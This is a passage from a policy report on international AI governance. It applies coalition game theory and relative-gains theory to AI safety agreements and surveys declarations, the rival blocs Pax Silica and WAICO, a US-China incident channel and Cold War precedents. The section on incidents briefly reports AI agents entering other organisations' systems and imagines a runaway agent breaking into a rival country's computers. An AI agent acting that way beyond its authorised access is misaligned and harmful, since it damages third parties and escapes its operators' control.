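Higher stakes make the problem worse. If the benefit doubles to 4, two states are enough to make restraint worthwhile, so only two remain in the agreement and it achieves a tenth of the possible gain. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett finds it depressing that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when it would do the most good. The threat of collapse if anyone leaves holds a coalition together. When the benefits are large, the remaining members have good reason to continue,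 so nobody believes the threat. This is a reason to doubt that the danger from advanced AI will force governments to cooperate, even if it is very great.

The same arithmetic explains the treaties that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described. If a measure brings each state that takes it a benefit of 2 for a burden of 1, whatever the other states do, all 20 states will sign a treaty requiring it and comply, because they would have taken the measure anyway.

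One reply to such models is that governments deal with each other for decades, and game theorists have shown that patient players who expect to meet again can sustain almost any level of cooperation by threatening to retaliate against cheats. Barrett objects that this result assumes nobody renegotiates. Punishing a cheat usually hurts the states that carry out the punishment, so after a breach they would rather strike a new bargain, and a government thinking of cheating knows this. He finds that once players can renegotiate, the result no longer holds in general for three or more players.

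He also thinks that scholars worry too much about compliance compared with membership. A member that cheats can gain at most what it would gain by behaving like a non-member, so a penalty severe enough to keep it from leaving will also deter cheating. Lesser breaches need only lesser penalties. A treaty with strict rules for members and no penalty for leaving gives its members a reason to go, as North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows. An elaborate audit system for an AI body would therefore achieve little unless membership were worth keeping.

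### Payments, penalties and members-only benefits

Governments can change these incentives in several ways, and the same example shows what each can do.

The four members could pay a fifth state to join. It would lose 5 by joining, the difference between 8 and 3, but its restraint would give the four members a total of 8, so they could pay it 5 and still come out ahead. But with five members in the coalition, any of the original four could leave, stop paying and get 8, because the remaining four would still gain from carrying on. Someone would therefore have to enforce the payments. Barrett finds more generally that when an agreement must enforce itself, payments alone make almost no difference to how much cooperation it can sustain.

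Payments worked better in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, because it combined them with the threat of trade restrictions. Rich members paid poorer ones for the cost of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals, contributing about $2.27 billion by July 2007. The treaty also banned trade in those chemicals, and in products containing them, with countries that had not joined.

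Suppose that in the 20-state example, an outsider loses 0.5 from each member's trade restrictions. It loses 5 by joining, so it will join once more than ten members restrict its trade. Four founders would impose a penalty of only 2, which is too little to attract anyone else. With 11 members, the penalty rises to 5.5 and all the other states join. The hard part of such a treaty is getting enough members to reach this tipping point.

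The members must also be willing to carry out the threat. The Montreal Protocol's members were willing to impose a trade ban because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty, but they never had to do so. Barrett is more doubtful about trade penalties for climate change, because nearly every product involves some emissions and the amount is hard to calculate. Penalties can also lead governments to demand weaker obligations so that they don't risk being penalised.

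Members of an AI agreement might close their markets to models that no recognised institute had tested. This threat is fairly credible, because a government that carried it out would also be protecting its own users. Members might also refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside the agreement. But trade measures work best against states that need what the members have. The states whose restraint matters most make the models and control much of the chip supply, so a coalition without the United States would be threatening a country it relies on for both.

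A benefit reserved for members, which economists call excludable, has the same effect as a penalty on outsiders. In the example, any members-only benefit worth more than 5 would bring in all 20 states. The World Trade Organization attracts members by offering access to other members' markets. An AI body could offer its members confidential test results, early warnings about dangerous capabilities, or help securing their computer systems. Most governments would value these, though the American government would value them less because it already receives much of this information from its own companies. Some benefits would also be hard to withhold. If evaluators found that a new model could attack banks, keeping the warning from non-members would leave weaknesses in a financial system that members also use.

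### What governments have signed

Diplomats have produced many texts on AI in a short time. The best known differ a good deal in who joined but much less in what they require.

| Instrument | Who joined | Who refused or stayed out | What it obliges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China and Britain | No government at the summit | Nothing; the signatories intend to cooperate on identifying risks |
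| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Nothing; it lists shared priorities |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries and two organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | None of the leading AI powers | Nothing; its principles are voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | 21 signatories by mid-June 2026, including the United States, Britain and the EU | China, among many others | States that ratify must make the use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
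| UN scientific panel, created August 2025 | Created without a vote; 117 states later voted to appoint its members | The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments | Nothing from states; the panel reports once a year |
| UN Global Dialogue, first held July 2026 | 163 national delegations | The United States attended, at working level | Nothing; states meet for up to two days a year |

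The New Delhi Declaration has the longest list of signatories and probably the lightest content. India's technology ministry announced 88 endorsements on 21 February 2026 and then added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The first 88 were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), which brings the total to 89 countries and two organisations. Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026) lists the United States, Britain and China among them. The principles are voluntary and include respect for national sovereignty, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) notes, so a government would have difficulty breaking them.

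The Council of Europe's convention is a better test because it is a treaty. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened both the negotiations and the treaty to countries outside Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026, less than a quarter of the number behind the New Delhi text. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the EU's single signature covers 27 countries, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if stronger obligations reduce membership.

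A state that signs the convention must also ratify it before the rules bind that state. The convention comes into force after five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU ratified in May 2026. The Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a register of signatures and ratifications, shows that Canada, Israel and Japan have signed but not ratified.

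Negotiators weakened even this treaty's obligations to attract members. Governments may either apply its rules directly to private companies or deal with the companies through "other appropriate measures", and the Dutch government records that Ukraine chose the second option. The treaty also exempts national security and most research on systems not yet in use. Since private companies build nearly all frontier models, and safety institutes most want to test those models before release, a state could comply fully without giving evaluators access to any model.

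The two UN bodies were designed for universal membership from the start. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research and produce one main report a year, which must be policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue brings governments and other groups together, and its two co-chairs write a summary. Both bodies cover only non-military AI. Staff support must come from the UN's existing resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions, so joining does not commit a government even to the second level of buy-in.

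The General Assembly created both bodies without a vote in August 2025. When it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States requested a vote. The appointments passed by 117 votes to two, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to Newsday, Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that the American delegate invoked sovereignty and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel itself but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated.

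The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in the same month. Neither text obliged it to do anything, so the depth of the obligations cannot explain why it accepted one and rejected the other. The forum seems to have mattered more, largely because of US rivalry with China. Britain's refusal in Paris is also hard to explain as a simple trade-off between membership and obligations, because its government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security. Weakening a text's obligations removes one reason to refuse it, but governments have others, and some may refuse because the text is too weak to be worth signing.

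The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part. The official attendance was a little lower. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) gives 163 national delegations and more than 3,000 participants, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Both country counts are far above the Network's ten members.

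*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, ODET, lists four points on which the co-chairs found emerging agreement: that AI has great promise and wide-ranging implications; that gaps in computing power, skills and data decide which countries benefit; that governments must protect human rights, and children in particular; and that no government or company can govern AI alone. It would have been surprising if any of the 163 delegations had disagreed with these points. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and the panel's first term runs until February 2029.

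### The case for including everyone

If wide agreements achieve so little, governments might want to negotiate only with the few countries that have advanced AI developers. The countries left out have good reasons to object.

They mainly argue that they will live with the consequences. Tanner and colleagues write that the panel's first report found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that countries outside the two leaders depend on technologies they neither develop nor fully control, and have little influence over the standards that govern them. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the Group of 77, the main bloc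 of developing countries at the UN, made "full inclusion" in AI governance a central demand when the General Assembly created the two bodies.

Legitimacy also matters in practice, because an agreement that uses penalties needs outsiders to accept them. When Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council in 2007, many countries without a seat there were angry because they thought the subject belonged in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. The debate ended without a resolution or a statement. Barrett uses the episode to ask who has the right to decide what a country must do and how severely to punish it for refusing. Trade restrictions might only start a trade war if other countries consider the deal they enforce unfair. If four countries wrote rules for AI and closed their markets to any country that ignored the rules, they could expect a similar reaction.

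Wide membership can also improve safety directly. A developer could escape a strict testing rule by moving its work to a country outside the agreement, much as heavy industry tends to move to countries without emissions limits. This danger is limited for now because large data centres are expensive and slow to build, but several governments with cheap energy would be happy to host them. A registry of AI incidents also becomes more useful with each country that reports to it, since a fault may first appear in a place where no developer has an office.

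But a body that includes everyone will work on what most of its members want. In the consultations before Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use and govern AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. China has also urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. This is a reasonable priority for a country with few computers, but a central body that followed it might spend more on training officials than on testing models. Some participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were more hopeful, because they thought the panel's report had widened the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security.

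### The case for starting small

Small groups negotiate faster. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of world trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%.

The trade talks also suggest that the dilemma can become less severe over time. The later agreement had more members than the earlier one and made deeper cuts. Countries that stayed out had watched the members trade with one another on better terms for decades, which gave them a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol developed similarly, and its members had amended or adjusted it seven times by 1998, 11 years after they negotiated it. Both agreements offered members benefits that outsiders could not get. Without such benefits, a small group may stay small, as the four states do in the model.

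States can also start small by narrowing the subject, since a large power that would reject a comprehensive treaty might accept one part of it. Cihon and colleagues cite the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, a US-led group that obtained non-binding commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Some scholars think it helped climate policy by getting around the deadlock at the UN, though voluntary commitments are open to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's objection.

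The choice of subject matters because not all cooperation requires sacrifice. Barrett distinguishes problems like the one in the model, where each state does best by letting others make the effort, from coordination problems, where each state wants to do whatever the others do. Countries that agree on a common format for incident reports or a common name for a type of risk have little reason to cheat afterwards, because a format that only one country uses is of no use to anyone. A wide agreement on such matters can also be effective. Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that countries reach "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Chatham House thinks this is feasible even while geopolitical tension rises, and that smaller coalitions could work out the details within the UN's wider forum. It also says that the UN process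 cannot bind the United States or China.

Opening an unreleased AI model to foreign evaluators, or delaying it because of what they find, is a different kind of problem because the developer's country bears most of the burden while everybody shares the benefit. The coalition model has the same feature, but it assumes 20 identical states, any four of which could form the coalition. In AI, four middle powers could easily agree to restrain themselves, but they would have almost no AI development to restrain. About 90% of the largest AI computing capacity is in two countries, so a coalition has to include both of them to make much difference. That leaves little choice about whom to invite, but it also makes the group very small, and Barrett sees a "huge qualitative difference" between games with two players and games with three. Two states that deal with each other constantly can sustain cooperation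 through the threat of retaliation, even if they are free to renegotiate, provided that each can see what the other is doing and wants an agreement.

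## Why rivalry between the United States and China limits agreement

The United States and China do not fully meet either condition. Each sees little of what the other's developers are doing, and each judges an agreement partly by how much the other would gain. The coalition model assumes that states do not care how much others gain. But a rival may refuse an agreement that would leave it better off because the other side would gain more. It may also refuse because it cannot check whether the other side complies, or because the checks would expose things of military value.

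### When the other side's gain counts as a loss

Scholars of international relations say that a state is concerned with relative gains when it judges an agreement partly by how much its rival would gain. Suppose an agreement would bring country A a gain of 10 and country B a gain of 14, and each scores it by subtracting 0.8 times its rival's gain from its own. A's score is 10 − 0.8 × 14 = −1.2, so it refuses, although the agreement would make it better off. B's score is 14 − 0.8 × 10 = 6, so it would accept. If negotiators can divide the same total equally, each country gains 12 and scores 12 − 0.8 × 12 = 2.4, so both accept.

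Both states will accept an unequal division of the total gain of 24, as long as each gets between about 10.7 and 13.3. But if each subtracts 0.95 of its rival's gain from its own, the range shrinks to between 11.7 and 12.3, and if each subtracts all of it, no division gives both a positive score. Nobody can estimate the gains from an AI testing agreement to within a few per cent, so two very suspicious governments might reject an even deal.

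Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that a state's partner may later become its enemy, and that no higher authority will protect the state if that partner has used their cooperation to grow stronger. Governments therefore consider how much their partners gain relative to them, as well as how much they gain themselves. He expected them to care less about this gap with an ally and more about it with an adversary, especially on security.

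Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains loses most of its effect once there are more than two states. If A has nine equal rivals and divides the same weight of 0.8 equally among them, B's gain of 14 lowers A's score by only about 1.2, so A's score is about 8.8, higher than with B as its only rival. A must also consider that if it refuses, B can make the deal with another state and both will pull ahead of A. Snidal accepted that concern about relative gains can block cooperation between two states that mainly compare themselves with each other.

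In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell modelled states that care only about their own welfare and varied what they could do to each other. If the losses from war are low enough to make it a real option, a state that gains more can turn its lead into military strength and use it against the other, so each has to worry about the other's gains. If the losses are too high, the same two states will cooperate even when one gains more.

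Powell's version fits the United States and China best. When Trump received Xi Jinping, China's president, in Washington in September 2026, their governments confirmed plans to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, most of these were non-sensitive, such as farm products and holiday decorations. Such goods have little military use, whereas AI can find weaknesses in an enemy's computer systems. Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead in AI and he did not want to share. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters. Snidal's argument gives little reason for optimism here, because the two countries are so far ahead of the rest that they mainly watch each other.

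Concern about relative gains also leaves few limits that both governments would like, because the leader fears losing its lead and the follower hopes to close the gap. A ceiling on the most capable models would bind the leader first and let the follower catch up. A limit on how fast each side may improve would preserve the gap, so the follower would presumably reject it. Trump complained that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

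### Checking compliance without giving away secrets

A government that agreed to restrain its developers would want to know that the other side was doing the same. Models are harder to check than missile silos, which satellites can photograph, because a model is a file that a developer can copy and run somewhere else. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. Chips are the easiest to track, since few companies make the most advanced ones and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity.

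The United States' chip rule of November 2026 gives some idea of how much work this involves. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a company headquartered in China with more than the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that compliance is complicated because a Chinese company may rent the computing power through an intermediary, several linked data centres may share the work, and a data centre may take on new customers after the chips arrive. Exporters must therefore keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and treat missing information as a warning sign.

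All of this is meant only to establish who is using the chips. An agreement to limit dangerous training would also require someone to establish, inside both China and the United States, what the chips are being used for.

Better monitoring can make a state less secure. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. For many weapons, no level of access meets both conditions. The same may be true of AI, since an inspector would need to see the model and records from which a competitor could learn a good deal about how to build it.

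Safety tests are especially sensitive because many of them check whether a model could help an attacker. If a model passes a test of hacking ability, the evaluators may be left with a working attack on real software. The results also show how well a developer's safeguards hold and, when a model fails, what the country's best model cannot yet do. Any intelligence service would want this information about a rival and would be reluctant to share its own, which is presumably one reason the NSA's cyber assessments are classified. Methods are less sensitive than results, so rivals can more easily discuss how to run a test than compare what they found.

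### What Washington says it wants

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026), he argued that bureaucracies and centralised control would hold back the use of AI. He said governance had to be local because peoples have different needs and interests. He was more worried that developing countries would fall behind because they lacked money and technical skills.

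He offered American technology as the answer. An export programme would include local companies in packages of American systems, several government agencies would help with finance, and volunteers from a new Tech Corps would help partner countries use AI in public services. He called this "real AI sovereignty", meaning that a country owns good technology and uses it as its people wish. He thought complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country.

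Kratsios objected to control but left room for technical cooperation. In the same speech he announced that NIST would work on standards for AI agents, and the United States has stayed in the Network. This policy might be compatible with a central body that only wrote testing methods, but not with one that could delay an American company's model.

The administration's own effort at cooperation is Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the chips, minerals, energy and other supplies that AI depends on. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. According to VOA (2026), the State Department said then that it wanted to rely less on suppliers who could use that reliance as a weapon, and that it did not mean to isolate any country. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, sounded more combative in a talk at the Hudson Institute, a Washington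 think tank. He presented Pax Silica as one part of a race that America intended to win. Other parts were building the best technology and making American-led systems the world's default.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full. The nine were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten agreed that they share the task of protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, such as ports, networks and power supplies, from theft and hostile control. The text mentions "hostile actors" but does not name any.

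The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, including one on the security and resilience of AI. Nobody promised to test a model or let a partner test one. The governments used different names for the technology, and according to a footnote, some of them use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.

### What Beijing says it wants

The day after the State Department announced the declaration, Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, was blunter, accusing the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. It argued that excluding China would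 raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' companies of a large market, and that a few countries have no right to set rules for everyone.

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Guterres attended the signing and the agreement invokes the UN Charter, but WAICO is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes.

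Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist who advises on BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, describes the treaty's rules in *Интеллектуальное большинство*. Any state may join, and each member has one vote on the council, which is supposed to decide by consensus but can fall back on a two-thirds majority. In principle, the members could therefore outvote China. But the headquarters is in Shanghai, and the treaty does not require the leading posts to rotate among regions. It also allows donations from governments, companies and individuals, with no limit on how much one donor may give, so a rich host could pay for most of the work and choose much of it.

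Sytnik also notes that WAICO has no permanent, independent scientific body and no compulsory way of settling disputes. Joining it does not require China to accept outside scrutiny of its developers, including testing. China supports an international AI organisation and the United States rejects one, but China might still refuse such scrutiny.

The two governments' offers to developing countries are rather similar. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, a series of AI cooperation centres, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also criticised restrictions on the export of advanced chips and described AI as a symphony of international cooperation, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). A country that is behind finds it easier to favour sharing, so China might well become less keen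 on it if its own companies took the lead.

WAICO is still being set up. By August it had 38 founding states. China was the first to ratify, and Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. Many other founders had not finished ratifying when Sytnik wrote, but members have held a first meeting in Beijing.

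### Who belongs to which group

| | The Network | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | November 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Members | Nine countries and the EU | 20 countries and the EU in June 2026 | 38 founding states by August 2026 |
| United States | Member | Leader | Outside |
| China | Outside | Outside | Host |
| Main work | Testing methods | AI supply chains | Training, standards and joint projects in civilian AI |

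The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists seven of the Network's ten members as Pax Silica participants: Australia, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Of the other three, France is covered only by the EU's signature, and Canada and Kenya are not listed. None of WAICO's founders is from the G7 or the EU. They include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa, Ethiopia, Serbia, Cuba and Iran.

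Therefore, neither the Network nor WAICO is a neutral starting point for a central body. A body that grew out of the Network would start with most of its members in an American-led coalition, which would give Beijing some reason to call it another small circle. One that grew out of WAICO would start without any of the governments that have run a joint test with the Network.

The division is not complete, however. India and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS with China and Russia, but they signed the San Francisco Declaration. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and became a founder of WAICO in July. Singapore, which belongs to both the Network and Pax Silica, was still considering an invitation to WAICO when Sytnik wrote. Such governments can reasonably want both American chips and Chinese training courses, and WAICO's treaty allows this.

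The United States may not let states belong to both groups. Sytnik reports that American officials have drafted a warning that states which also join the Chinese organisation could lose their place in Pax Silica. If the United States acts on it, states would have to choose between the two. The trade penalties in the coalition model were meant to bring outsiders into a single agreement. With two separate groups, they would make each more exclusive, and could make it harder for a country like Singapore to carry testing methods from one to the other.

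### What the rivals have agreed

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit, the White House said that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The next talks were to take place by November. However, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had not reached a formal AI agreement.

An incident might involve an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. OpenAI's agents had already entered other organisations' systems that summer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on events that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

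Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the United States and China could warn each other about serious AI incidents, each government would have to require its main AI companies to report them at home, since it cannot pass on a warning it has not received. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. They would also need technical staff, who could come from existing safety institutes. The United States had made little progress on domestic reporting, since the White House Accord does not require it.

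Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, set out a wider agenda for the dialogue on 10 November. It would cover rapid warnings, how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also said the two sides would discuss sharing testing methods. This is the closest the two governments have come to the Network's subject, though sharing methods would not give either access to the other's models.

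Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to Rediff (2026), the Chinese news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". The American side had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared, so the understanding on military decisions rests on Bessent's description alone.

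If Bessent described it accurately, it goes further than the statement that Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or that an officer approves a list of hundreds that software has drawn up. Neither government could tell which the other was doing, and neither has proposed a way to check.

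The incident channel was not working in mid-November. VOA reported that people with knowledge of the preparations had told Reuters the two sides were still relying on direct contact between senior officials. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the result so far as an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism, whose scope and operation were unclear. That is weaker than what the White House had announced two months earlier. By early December, neither government had publicly indicated that the channel had opened.

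The G20 summit in Miami was not due until 14 and 15 December. Trump said that Xi would attend, and the two expected to hold their fourth meeting since May. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, had reported in July that the United States was cutting back the agenda and treating the summit mainly as a setting for that meeting. Any progress on AI in Miami is therefore more likely to come from the two leaders than from the G20 as a whole.

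### Chip controls in the same week

The new chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The Commerce Department had filed it on 16 November, and China threatened countermeasures the next day. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and the new rule was mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in foreign data centres.

US limits on Chinese companies' access to computing power may slow Chinese AI more than any agreement now under discussion. Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ* (2026) relays a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the companies, that Z.ai might have to postpone its next main model from late 2026 to early 2027 or later. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, thought the gap between its large models could grow from six months to a year or more if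 it lost all access to foreign computing power.

A government that can restrain a rival on its own has less reason to make concessions for an agreement. This is the relative-gains problem again. A treaty would also limit the United States, whereas the chip rule puts most of the burden on China. An invitation to discuss safety looks less friendly to Beijing when it arrives in the same week as new restrictions. Still, neither side cancelled the talks, which suggests that both consider limited discussion of accidents worthwhile even during their dispute over chips.

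The rule also affected American allies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters now need licences for Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that chips sent there will end up in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports new licence requirements for the United Arab Emirates and immediate disruption for some Israeli chip designers. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before the department filed the rule. A state that joins a coalition to secure its supplies might expect better treatment, and Singapore may now find WAICO's invitation a little more attractive.

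The rule could help an international testing body in one way, by formally cancelling a Biden administration regulation that controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That regulation was never enforced, but it might have required an American developer to get a licence before sending an unreleased model to foreign evaluators.

American politics is unlikely to reduce the pressure to restrict chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and that members of both parties wanted stricter export controls in the annual defence bill. They had become more suspicious after reports that Chinese intelligence might have targeted the head of Nvidia. A change of party in Washington might therefore bring more support for AI regulation at home but less willingness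 to cooperate with China. McGuire thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

### Two agreements from the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union were much more hostile to each other during the Cold War than the United States and China are now, yet they still reached some useful agreements. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced his decision to withdraw the missiles by radio, partly to save time. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. It was working ten weeks later, whereas the AI channel still had no published procedure ten weeks after the Washington summit of 2026.

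The hotline was easy to agree on because it gave neither side an advantage and revealed only what a leader chose to send. Each side could test the line by sending a message, so no other verification was needed. But a hotline is almost useless unless both sides are willing to talk, and Chinese officials sometimes have not been. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

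The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 regulated how American and Soviet ships and aircraft behaved towards each other. They had been following and threatening one another for years, and some ships had collided. The two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, use standard signals, refrain from simulated attacks on each other's ships and give notice of dangerous exercises. They also exchanged information about incidents, and officers from both sides met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail. Relative gains were therefore not at issue, because avoiding collisions weakened neither fleet.

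The agreement also needed almost no separate verification, because when a Soviet destroyer came too close to an American one, both crews saw it. Regular meetings between professional sailors also helped, because the sailors shared an interest in staying alive and could deal with complaints without involving their leaders.

An AI incident is harder to handle in this way. A private company may be the first to know and has reasons to keep quiet, and the victim may not know for weeks that anything has happened or where it came from. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government warned about a runaway agent would have to decide which it faced, and a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. A government that reports a real accident admits that its own company broke into a rival's systems and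 reveals something about what the company's agents can do.

These problems make an AI channel less reliable than the naval agreement, but it could still be useful because both governments would rather hear an awkward explanation than mistake an accident for the start of a war. The naval precedent suggests that they should name the people who will talk, have them meet regularly when nothing is wrong, and keep the size of each side's AI programme out of the talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University similarly thought that the most realistic immediate aim was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

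### Leaving defence out

Most multilateral AI agreements leave out military AI. WAICO's treaty covers only civilian uses, and the UN bodies and the Council of Europe's convention have similar exclusions.

The military exclusion makes these agreements much easier to sign. A defence ministry has less reason to object to an agreement that does not cover its work. Governments do not have to reveal what their armed forces can do, and negotiators can avoid discussing inspections, which few armies would accept. The exclusion also lets countries on opposite sides of a war attend the same meeting. Without it, there would probably be fewer agreements and far fewer members.

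The drawback is that the military exclusion covers some of the most dangerous uses of AI, and its limits are hard to define. A warship is plainly military, but the same general-purpose model can write a company's software, help a hospital and look for weaknesses in a power grid. If a defence ministry uses the model, a government could claim that the whole model is exempt. The most important American tests are also moving towards the security agencies, which would put the tests beyond the reach of a civilian body even when the developer and most of its customers are civilian.

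Delegates do not always respect the boundary. According to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, an Iranian official at WAICO's first meeting blamed American and Israeli military AI for the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in Iran and called for action against the military use of AI. WAICO has no mandate to investigate the accusation, and neither the United States nor Israel is a member.

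For now, the United States and China discuss military AI mainly with each other. This makes some sense, because they have the most to hide and would hide it from a larger meeting. But everyone else has to rely on what the two governments choose to report. It would help if governments exempted only particular military uses, such as the software in a weapon, and still required tests of any general-purpose model that a company intends to sell to the public. The armed forces could then keep their own versions secret, and civilian evaluators would still see the model that most people use.

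## Hybrid models and how they would stand up to political shocks

A hybrid model has to treat each function separately because rival governments are more willing to share testing methods than results, and least willing to share the power to stop a release.

### Dividing the work by function

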